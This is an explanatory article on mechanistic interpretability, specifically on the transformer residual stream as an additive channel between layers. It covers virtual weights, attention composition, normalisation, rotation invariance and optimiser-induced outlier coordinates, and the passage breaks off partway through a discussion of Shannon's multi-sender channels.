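# The residual stream as an additive communication channel between transformer layers

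## What is the residual stream, and why is it called a communication channel?

The residual stream is a vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Transformers are the neural networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they keep one such vector for each piece of text they process. The vector begins as a numerical code for that piece. Since 2021, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have described the stream as a communication channel because earlier layers write to it and later layers read from it. Nobody disputes that the layers add to the stream, but it is less obvious that this amounts to communication, or that calling it a channel is more informative than the older account of a network as a chain of functions.

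### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the stream (768 in GPT-2 small and 1,600 in the largest GPT-2). GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, and the sum is the starting value of the stream. An unembedding matrix turns the stream's final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

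In between come the layers. Each has an attention part followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, and each part adds its result to the vector it started from. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give the update in two steps. With $x^{(\ell)}$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, it reads

$$x' = x^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(x^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad x^{(\ell)} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x').$$

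Applying this again and again from the embedding $x^{(0)}$ upwards gives a plain sum. If $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are the vectors that the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$ added, then

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big).$$

The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. The MLP in layer 7 computes its term from a vector that already contains everything layers 1 to 6 added. (Real transformers also rescale the vector before each part uses it. Most of this literature leaves that step, layer normalisation, out of the notation.)

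The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the stream vector at each position by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value, each often 64 or 128 numbers long. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score for that pair, and a softmax over all positions up to $i$ turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings the result back to stream width:

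$$\text{write at position } i \;=\; W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

Attention heads are the only parts of the network that move information between token positions. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, while its values and output matrix determine what information it takes from those positions and in what form it adds that information to the residual stream.

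The MLP part works on each position separately. It is a large set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream $x$ with a fixed vector $r$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds $g(r \cdot x)\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is another fixed vector. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as a separate reader and writer, with one direction for reading and one for writing. Heads, neurons and whole MLP blocks all count as components, because each reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds a vector back.

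### From gated shortcuts to a plain sum

The design is older than the transformer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper that introduced the channel description, trace it to the LSTM and to highway networks, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network from the 1990s that processes a sequence step by step and holds values in a memory cell, with learned gates that control what the cell takes in and what it forgets. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, turned the same device from time to depth. An ordinary layer computes $y = H(x)$ and passes on nothing else. A highway layer computes

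$$y = H(x)\,T(x) + x\,\big(1 - T(x)\big),$$

where the gate $T(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so that the layer can pass its input along almost untouched. Srivastava and colleagues trained such networks with 100 layers, a depth at which their ordinary networks did much worse than at ten. When they looked inside trained 50-layer networks, they saw most values stay constant over many layers, with the bulk of the change in roughly the first 10 layers for a network that classified handwritten digits and the first 30 for one that classified small photographs.

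Later that year, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) removed the gate in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Each layer of their residual network, or ResNet, computes $y = F(x) + x$, where the added $x$ is called a shortcut. The network is called "residual" because the layer learns only the difference between its input and the desired output. They wanted to solve a practical problem, which was that past a certain depth, adding layers to an ordinary network made it worse even on its own training data. On the ImageNet photograph collection, a plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had the lower error, 25.03% against 27.88%. He and colleagues wrote that, unlike in a highway network, whose gates can close, in a ResNet "all information is always passed through".

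The first ResNets differed from the transformer because they applied a nonlinear function after every addition. Three months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved that function into the branch so that the shortcut passed the state on unchanged. They derived the same sum as above, in which the state at any depth equals the state at any shallower depth plus the outputs of the layers in between. In a plain network, by contrast, the state is a long product of matrices applied to the input. They also tested the effect of altering the shortcut. Halving the signal on every shortcut of a 110-layer network stopped it from training properly. Halving the branches as well gave an error of 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unaltered network. With unchanged signals on the shortcuts, they trained a network of 1,001 layers.

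So researchers were writing about signals travelling along a path five years before anyone described a transformer as a set of components that communicate. But He and colleagues wanted to get signals and gradients (the quantities that determine how each weight changes in training) through a deep stack of layers. They did not address which layers use which other layers' output.

### The stream as a draft of the prediction

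The first influential attempt to look at the running sum inside a language model was the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The method multiplies the vector from an intermediate layer of GPT-2 by the unembedding matrix, as if the network had ended there. The early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. The guesses then improved and settled, often well before the last of the 48 layers. For example, after "GPT-3, an", the middle layers predicted "enormous" and "massive". nostalgebraist interpreted these results as the network refining a guess a little at each layer.

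The post also gives a good explanation of why the logit lens works on GPT-2, which is that a layer of the form $x + f(x)$ leaves the vector in the same coordinates unless training favours changing them. If a network computed exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotated the vector at every layer, no information would be lost, but the logit lens would return gibberish because the unembedding matrix would fit only the last layer.

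In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They suspect that the way features are represented changes from layer to layer. Their solution, the tuned lens, applies a small trained correction to each layer's output before decoding it. The resulting predictions converge smoothly and improve with depth, which supports the refinement view (Belrose and colleagues call it "iterative inference"), although each layer needs its own correction.

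One of nostalgebraist's examples fits the view less well. In a passage that uses the word "plasma" twice in similar sentences, GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the top guess only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the vector still gives that word an unusually high rank through the later layers, even though a different word comes next. Nostalgebraist guessed that the network retains rare words so that later positions can copy them. The post offers this explanation tentatively, based on a plot of a single passage. If it is right, part of the vector at that position carries information for later positions and plays no role in predicting the next token there.

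### The stream as a channel

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, to trace how particular heads work together. They preferred the name "residual stream" to the common "embedding" partly because they believed space in the vector is often reserved for information about tokens other than the current one. They thought of the residual stream as a channel because "it doesn't do any processing itself and all layers communicate through it".

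Layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly. Each layer applies a matrix to the stream before doing anything else, and another matrix to its result before adding it back. The same is true of each attention head. The usual textbook formula joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues showed is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the stream. They considered this linearity unusual even compared with ResNets, which apply a nonlinear function either on the stream or at each point of access to it. Because of this linearity, multiplying a later layer's read matrix by an earlier layer's write matrix gives "virtual weights" that link the two layers directly. It also means that no coordinate of the stream is special, since rotating the stream along with every matrix that touches it would leave the network's behaviour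 unchanged.

Different messages can occupy different subspaces of the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and, by the 2021 paper's estimate, up to tens of thousands in large ones, while one head reads and writes through 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore easily write to disjoint sets of directions and never affect each other, and a layer can send different information to different later layers. The number of dimensions makes this separation possible but doesn't guarantee that training produces it.

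Elhage and colleagues explain that once a layer writes information to a subspace of the residual stream, it persists there "unless another layer actively deletes it". In this picture, the stream's dimensions work like computer memory.

Memory in the residual stream is scarce. The token embeddings and the unembedding mostly occupy a small fraction of its dimensions, leaving the rest free, but many neurons share that space. In a 50-layer transformer with four neurons per stream dimension in each layer, there are about 100 times as many neurons as stream dimensions before layer 25, and about as many neurons again after it. These neurons all share the same stream, so Elhage and colleagues expected its bandwidth to be in high demand and the stream itself to be hard to interpret.

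"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports hints that some components of trained transformers delete information from the residual stream, which the paper calls "memory management". Some MLP neurons have write directions nearly opposite to their read directions, so when such a neuron detects something in the stream, it adds the negative of it. Some attention heads appear to do much the same. The paper cautions that the deletion might happen only under certain conditions. Its contribution statement says that Nelson Elhage's discovery of evidence for such neurons informed the channel framing, so the framing is based partly on observations of trained models as well as on algebra.

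These claims have different kinds of support. Apart from normalisation, the residual stream's linearity follows from the architecture, so it holds even in an untrained network. The scarcity of dimensions, at least relative to potential demand, can be shown by counting. Whether components actually keep their information separate, leave each other's information intact, or remove information that is no longer needed depends on training, and in 2021 the evidence that they do came from toy models and a few suggestive weights.

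### The same network as a chain of functions

None of this replaces the textbook account, in which a network is a chain of functions and each one takes the whole output of the one before. If $f_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ does, including the addition, then the layers of a transformer compute

$$x^{(L)} = f_L\big(f_{L-1}(\cdots f_1(x^{(0)})\cdots)\big),$$

just as those of any other layered network do. This function-composition description is complete and correct. It has no place for the statement that layer 9 uses something from layer 2, because layer 9 receives a single vector from layer 8 and the formula does not divide that vector into parts.

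An example from the 2021 paper shows how the three accounts differ. In the two-layer models, a head in the first layer copies information about the preceding token into each position. A head in the second layer builds its keys from that information, which lets it find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues named the second head an induction head. The function composition account covers only the fact that the second layer acts on the output of the first. The refinement view fits the first head poorly, because what that head writes is not a better guess about the next token. In the channel description, the first head is the sender, the second head is the receiver, and the information about the preceding token is the message.

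Elhage and colleagues saw the logit lens as exploiting the same linear structure as their own work. But since the stream is a sum of contributions from many heads and neurons, they preferred to study those contributions and how they connect. Both views can be right about the same network, because a single write to the stream may push the prediction towards a better word and also leave information for a later head to use.

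### How the wording became standard

By late 2026, definitions of the residual stream had come to include the channel description. In a box of basic notions, Barez and colleagues state that the residual stream "serves as the shared communication channel", and they cite the 2021 paper for the general picture. A recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), uses the phrase under the heading "iterative refinement", merging the views from 2020 and 2021.

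*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to measure a language model's uncertainty, calls the stream "the unique channel through which components communicate across layers and positions" because every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. The paper leaves newer designs with several streams for future work. The reasoning is sound for a standard transformer, where anything one component passes to a later one must go through the stream. However, it assumes that components communicate and does not show that any particular component passes anything on.

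Addition alone does not guarantee that a component's signal reaches every later layer. The vector it adds remains a term in the sum, but a later layer can add the negative of that vector, canceling the signal for the layers that follow. Elhage and colleagues allowed for this in their original claim, but some later work omits the exception. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), a paper on making models refuse harmful requests, infers from the additive structure that any signal a component introduces "is preserved and propagated to all downstream layers".

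## What does a later layer receive when earlier outputs are summed?

A later layer receives a single vector for each token, and nothing in that vector marks which part came from which earlier layer. However, every component starts by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition. Suppose the stream holds $x = w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_n$, where $w_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the writes so far. Leaving layer normalisation aside for the moment, a component with read matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ then gets

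$$W_{\text{in}}\,x \;=\; W_{\text{in}}\,w_0 + W_{\text{in}}\,w_1 + \dots + W_{\text{in}}\,w_n .$$

A later layer's input is exactly the sum of the inputs it would have received from each earlier output alone. The next section covers whether one output's share of that input counts as a message.

### An example in four dimensions

If a residual stream of width 4 starts with the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0), component A adds (0, 2, 0, 0) and component B adds (0, 0.5, 1, 0), a later layer receives the sum, (1, 2.5, 1, 0). Two neurons in that layer read the sum along different directions.

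| Term in the stream | Vector | Read along (0, 1, 0, 0) | Read along (0, 1, −0.5, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A's write | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B's write | (0, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | (1, 2.5, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 2 |

The first neuron gets 2.5, which combines contributions from A and B. It would get the same number if A wrote 2.5 along the second coordinate and B wrote nothing. If training has tuned this neuron to A, then B's contribution of 0.5 is interference.

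The second neuron receives exactly 2, all from A, because its read direction is perpendicular to B's write. If B is a neuron, this holds however strongly B fires, since a neuron always writes along the same line. Avoiding an attention head's output is harder because the head can write anywhere in a subspace of about 64 dimensions, and the read direction must be perpendicular to the whole subspace.

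The second neuron excludes B's write by reading the third coordinate with a weight of −0.5, which also makes it sensitive to other writes to that coordinate. A further write of (0, 0, 1, 0) from another component would lower its input from 2 to 1.5, while the first neuron's input would stay at 2.5. A direction in $d$ dimensions can be perpendicular to at most $d-1$ independent writes. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions and 36,864 neurons, that limit is 767.

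### Virtual weights

If a component computes internal values $a$ and writes $W_{\text{out}}\,a$, a later component that reads with $W_{\text{in}}$ receives $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}\,a$ from it. The product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ is the virtual weight matrix for that pair. For two neurons, it is a single number, the dot product of the later neuron's read direction with the earlier neuron's write direction. In the example above, the virtual weight from B to the second neuron is zero.

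For two whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, the matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, or about 9.4 million numbers. These numbers are far from independent because the blocks are connected through the 768-dimensional residual stream, which limits the matrix's rank to at most 768.

The formula for virtual weights is the same whether the two components are in neighbouring layers or twenty layers apart, but it captures only the direct link between them. A write from layer 2 also changes what layers 3 to 8 compute and write, and layer 9 reads those writes too. Layer 2 can therefore influence layer 9 even if the virtual weight between them is zero. A later section covers how large virtual weights are in trained models, which has to be measured.

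### Three ways into an attention head

An attention head reads the residual stream through three matrices, one each for the query, key and value, so an earlier layer's output can affect it in three ways. Elhage and colleagues called these Q-, K- and V-composition.

In Q-composition, an earlier layer's output becomes part of the query and changes which positions the head attends to from the current position. In K-composition, it becomes part of the key and changes which later positions attend to this one. In V-composition, it becomes part of the value and changes what the head copies, given the attention weights. The induction head described in the previous section depends on K-composition.

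Queries and keys complicate the bookkeeping because the attention score multiplies one by the other. Up to a constant factor, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \; w_{a,i}^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, w_{b,j},$$

where $w_{a,i}$ is the $a$-th term in the stream at position $i$. Each term of the score belongs to a pair of writes, one at each position. With three terms in each stream, as in the example, a score has nine parts. The decomposition is still exact, but a writer no longer has a share of its own that is independent of what other components wrote at the other position.

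V-composition is simpler. When head $h_2$ moves information that head $h_1$ has already moved, the two act like one head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and weights $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, where $W_{OV}$ stands for $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the preceding token together move information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and guessed that virtual heads might be moving information from two tokens back instead.

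### Expanding a small model into paths

The same algebra extends to a whole network, provided it has no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues write a one-layer, attention-only transformer as a product with one factor for each stage and then multiply it out:

$$T = W_U\Big(I + \sum_{h} A^{h}\otimes W_{OV}^{h}\Big)W_E \;=\; W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_U$ the unembedding and $I$ the identity, which stands for the stream passing on unchanged. The symbol $\otimes$ means that $A^h$ mixes token positions while the matrix to its right acts on each position's vector separately. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which. Each of the other terms is the path through one head.

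A second layer adds another bracket, and multiplying out gives

$$T = W_U W_E + \sum_{h\in H_1\cup H_2} A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) + \sum_{h_2\in H_2}\sum_{h_1\in H_1} A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\otimes\big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\big).$$

With 12 heads in each layer, that makes 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a virtual head. To find out how much the 144 mattered in a trained two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues ran it several times with its attention patterns held at their recorded values. In each run they replaced the heads' outputs with ones saved from the run before, which limits how many heads a path can pass through. The paths through two heads turned out to have little effect on the model's loss. (This doesn't make composition unimportant there, because the induction heads work through their keys and so act on the attention patterns, which the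 test held fixed.)

The expansion also explains an error that one-layer models make. The source and current tokens together determine how strongly a head attends, but the source token alone determines which next tokens the head favours. So if a head makes both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after an earlier "keep", it must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such mistaken pairings in their models' weights.

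### Where the exactness ends

The shares from earlier layers add up in a component's input, and in an attention layer's output if its attention patterns are held fixed, but not after a component applies a nonlinear function. Suppose the first neuron in the example outputs $\max(0,\; r\cdot x - 2.2)$. It outputs 0.3 with both writes present but 0 with either A's or B's alone, so there is no sensible way to divide the 0.3 between them. The softmax in an attention head has a similar effect, since raising the score for one position lowers the weight on all the others. For the same reason, a path expansion has to stop at each MLP neuron and start again from its output.

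Layer normalisation causes a different sort of trouble, because it comes before the read. In GPT-2 and most later models, each part of a layer works on a normalised copy of the stream,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned gains and offsets, one per coordinate. Most of this is harmless. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, and so is multiplying by $\gamma$, so an analyst can merge both into the read matrix and turn $\beta$ into a constant. What remains is the division by $\sigma$, which depends on everything in the stream. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square, $\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i x_i^2}$.

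In the example, the stream (1, 2.5, 1, 0) has a root mean square of about 1.44, and dividing by it reduces the first neuron's input from 2.5 to about 1.74. If another component then writes (0, 0, 0, 6), the dot product doesn't change, because this vector is perpendicular to the read direction. But the root mean square rises to about 3.33, so the neuron's input drops to 0.75. A's part of that input falls from 1.39 to 0.60 and B's from 0.35 to 0.15, so A still accounts for four fifths of it.

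Normalisation changes the overall size of the sum but keeps the proportions of the earlier outputs the same. For a given input, one can record the scale, treat it as a constant, and still split the later layer's input exactly into contributions from each earlier output. However, this split doesn't give the exact effect of removing an output, because removing one changes the scale for all the others.

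### Trained models that use the scale

Trained networks contain writes that work much like the vector (0, 0, 0, 6). *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small that have large write vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. The unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

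To see what such writes might do, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in loss twice, once letting the final normalisation respond and once holding its scale fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the six neurons they had picked out. These six neurons lengthen the stream vector, and the normalisation then shrinks all the logits. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the candidate tokens hardly changes. The team saw the same kind of neuron in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2. Someone looking only at virtual weights would have concluded that these neurons were nearly disconnected from the output.

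*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in every layer of current models. In Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, a few fixed coordinates of the stream hold very large values for almost every token. In one 24.6-billion-parameter model, the coordinate was number 304, and its gain $\gamma$ fell as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. The large value increases the divisor, which shrinks the other coordinates, and the tiny gain then almost removes the large coordinate from what the layer reads.

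When Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models with the stream's values capped at 100 or below, training diverged. I wouldn't put too much weight on that result, because the cap also limited the extreme values at the first token, which serve a separate purpose in attention. In a model with gated attention, which no longer needed those extreme values, even a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003. The large fixed coordinates seem to help, but only slightly.

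### Taking layer normalisation out

One way to avoid the problem of the varying scale $\sigma$ is to replace it with a constant. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this in GPT-2 small, using the average of $\sigma$ over some sample text. Replacing it in every layer at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing it in one normalisation at a time, with some further training in between, worked. After about 500 million tokens of training, the model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a normal GPT-2 small that had the same extra training. On The Pile, a second collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by about the same amount.

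*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On filtered text, the altered models' loss was between 0.03 and 0.10 above that of the best unaltered version. On the unfiltered text, the largest altered model had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, because its predictions were extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences.

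Models without normalisation make it possible to test how much error comes from treating the normalisation scale as fixed. Direct logit attribution does this when it estimates a head's effect on the prediction by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding matrix, with the scale held at its recorded value. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting the output and letting the scale adjust. In the original GPT-2 small, the two differed by an average of 49% of the true effect. In the model without normalisation they agreed exactly, because there is no scale to adjust. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in a value from another run, was no more accurate without normalisation. Its errors presumably come from the other nonlinear functions.

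Both papers conclude that normalisation plays no large part in how a finished model works. Their loss figures support this fairly well for GPT-2, but removing normalisation did change the models in other ways. Stolfo's confidence neurons stopped having any effect, and the altered GPT-2 medium's predictions were less spread out, with an entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The stream vector at the first token grows to several times the length of the others in the original model, but stays at an ordinary length in the altered one. An exact account of a model without normalisation is therefore only a good guess about the original.

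When Qiu and colleagues trained a model from the start with normalisation replaced by a function that acts on each coordinate separately, the largest values in the stream dropped from about 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose by 0.259. I think normalisation matters more for training a model than for running it afterwards, though Qiu and colleagues say they did not look into why the rescaling helps.

Work in 2026 has made normalisation easier to remove. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually replaces each normalisation with a fixed linear map, optionally keeping the last one to stop the overall scale from drifting. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes all 25 normalisations from a GPT-2-sized model with a modified attention function, increasing the loss by 0.0087.

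### Post-norm and parallel designs

The sum so far describes "pre-norm" models, which normalise a copy of the stream for each read and leave the stream itself alone. The original transformer of 2017 was "post-norm". It normalised the stream after every addition:

$$x^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x^{(\ell-1)} + F_\ell(x^{(\ell-1)})\big).$$

In a post-norm model, every later normalisation rescales an early write, so the stream is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. The proportions between writes therefore depend on the normalisation scales too. Suppose A and B make the same writes as before, and RMSNorm follows each one. The normalisation after A's write shrinks it before B's write is added, so when the first neuron reads the stream, A's contribution is about 3.6 times B's, compared with 4 times in the pre-norm version.

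Some models, such as GPT-J and Pythia, run the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel:

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x^{(\ell-1)}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x^{(\ell-1)}).$$

The stream is a plain sum here too, but a layer's MLP can't read what the attention heads in the same layer write. One can still compute the virtual weights between those heads and the MLP, but they describe a connection that the network never uses.

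### The freedom to rotate the stream

The previous section mentioned that no coordinate of the stream is special. To see why, take any rotation matrix $R$, for which $R^\top R = I$. Replace the embedding $W_E$ by $RW_E$, every write matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$, and every read matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$. The stream becomes $Rx$, and each component reads

$$W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}R\,x = W_{\text{in}}\,x,$$

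which is what it read before. So every component computes the same values and the model gives the same output. The virtual weights don't change either, as $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R W_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$. In the four-dimensional example, turning the second and third coordinates by 45° makes A's write (0, 1.41, 1.41, 0) and the first neuron's read direction (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0). Their dot product is still 2.

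Without normalisation, $R$ could be any invertible matrix, provided its inverse is applied on the reading side. With RMSNorm, once its gains have been folded into the read matrices, $R$ must also preserve length. Virtual weights are the same under all of these changes. The angle between two writes can change if $R$ doesn't preserve length, so it is meaningful only because RMSNorm depends on the length of the stream vector.

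Chip designers use this freedom. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip that stores the stream of a translation model in 8-bit numbers. A few very large coordinates used up the 8-bit range, and the output was garbage. Rotating the stream spread the large values over all coordinates and restored the exact reference translation.

Separately trained models also seem to end up with different rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares copies of the same architecture trained from different random starts. A dictionary of features fitted to one copy's stream failed completely on another's. After a single fitted rotation, it reconstructed 85–99% of the variance in Pythia-70m, a small open model. The match between individual features' firing patterns improved much less, from at most 0.07 to 0.25–0.44, so the copies differ by more than a rotation.

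### Trained models favour some coordinates anyway

Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times those of any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a strong feature should lie along some random direction and contribute a little to each coordinate, so the paper investigated why the large values line up with the axes.

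The researchers measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values in a set are far larger than the rest. The coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the trained model's residual stream was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it to almost exactly 3.

Layer normalisation and floating-point rounding were two of three suspected causes of the heavy tails in the residual stream. Layer normalisation treats coordinates separately through its gains and its mean, but a model trained with neither had tails at least as heavy. Rounding can work better when large and small quantities sit in different coordinates, but rotating a finished model hardly changed its loss, and models trained with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers learned as well as the ordinary one. In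 these models the stream's kurtosis was close to 3. Where every layer shared the same rotation, the heavy tails reappeared once the vectors were rotated back into the coordinates in which the layers compute.

Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. For example, if the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step has the same size in every coordinate, so it goes along (1, 1). If one rotates the problem by 45°, lets Adam take its step and rotates back, the step goes along (1, 0). Plain gradient descent goes along (3, 1) in both cases.

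In 2023, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but did not conclude that it was the cause, and they suggested experiments that might settle the question. Caples and Neuhaus ran one in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024). They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no preferred coordinates. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the value for a normal distribution, while with SGD it stayed at about that value. SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps, but they trained both models to the same loss, so the difference did not arise because one model had learned less.

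Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, got a matching result with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, where the kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. They then built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing its averages and then rotates the update back. This removed the outliers with no loss of performance. I find this the most convincing of the experiments because it keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes and removes only their dependence on the model's own coordinates.

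The learning rate and the optimiser also affect how large the outliers get. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) reports that higher learning rates make them worse with every optimiser it tested. The outliers were mildest with Muon, a newer optimiser that Singh shows is unaffected by rotations of this kind. One team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with Muon and found it much easier to compress to 4 bits than one trained with Adam, but they also changed the normalisation and the embedding. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that it is still unclear how much the optimiser contributed to that result.

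The large values are also not just training noise. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that their size correlates with how common a token is in the training data. Qiu and colleagues made them much smaller, while still using Adam, by giving the model a separate gate for rescaling its activations.

I think these findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Adam explains why a large value sits in one coordinate, but not why the stream has a large component in some fixed direction at all. Kurtosis can't detect such a component once it is spread across coordinates. For example, a rotation can turn the write (0, 0, 0, 6) into (3, 3, 3, 3), so that no coordinate stands out. The vector's length is unchanged, and under RMSNorm it still cuts the first neuron's input from 1.74 to 0.75.

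## If outputs are added together, is anything transmitted?

Adding vectors loses the individual vectors, which is the main reason to doubt that a transformer's layers transmit anything to one another. In the four-dimensional example, A could have written all of the second coordinate and B none of it, and the later layer would have received the same sum. Far more combinations are possible in a real model such as GPT-2 small, which adds 25 768-dimensional vectors at each position: the embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Someone who knew only the total could choose 24 of them freely and then set the last one to make the sum correct, so the combinations that give the same total fill a space of 24 × 768 = 18,432 dimensions.

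The exact split of a reader's input into one share per writer doesn't answer this objection, because the same algebra works for writes that never happened. For any vector $u$ whatsoever,

$$W_{\text{in}}\,x = W_{\text{in}}\,u + W_{\text{in}}\,(x-u).$$

The two shares add up to the input exactly, even though no component wrote $u$. Linearity lets an analyst divide the input among imaginary writers as well as real ones. Showing that A transmitted something therefore requires a further fact about A and the reader, and which fact is required depends on what one means by transmission.

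### Two senders and one sum

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives the standard definition of communication, which is reproducing at one point, at least approximately, a message selected at another. The system has to work for every message in a set of possible messages. A source produces the message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and a receiver normally undoes what the transmitter did and passes the result to a destination. The channel is "merely the medium used to transmit the signal". This fits the reason Elhage and colleagues gave for calling the residual stream a channel, which was that it does no processing of its own.

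Shannon's scheme has one transmitter, but engineers later extended the theory to many senders whose signals add up in a shared medium. For example, when two people talk at once, their voices add up to a single pressure wave at a listener's ear, but the listener can often still follow either of them.

The simplest case is the binary adder channel. Each of two senders transmits a 0 or a 1, and the receiver gets only the sum $Y = X_1 + X_2$. A sum of 0 or 2 settles both bits, while a sum of 1 leaves open which sender transmitted the 1. If both senders pick their bits at random, the sum is 1 half of the time, and the information in it is

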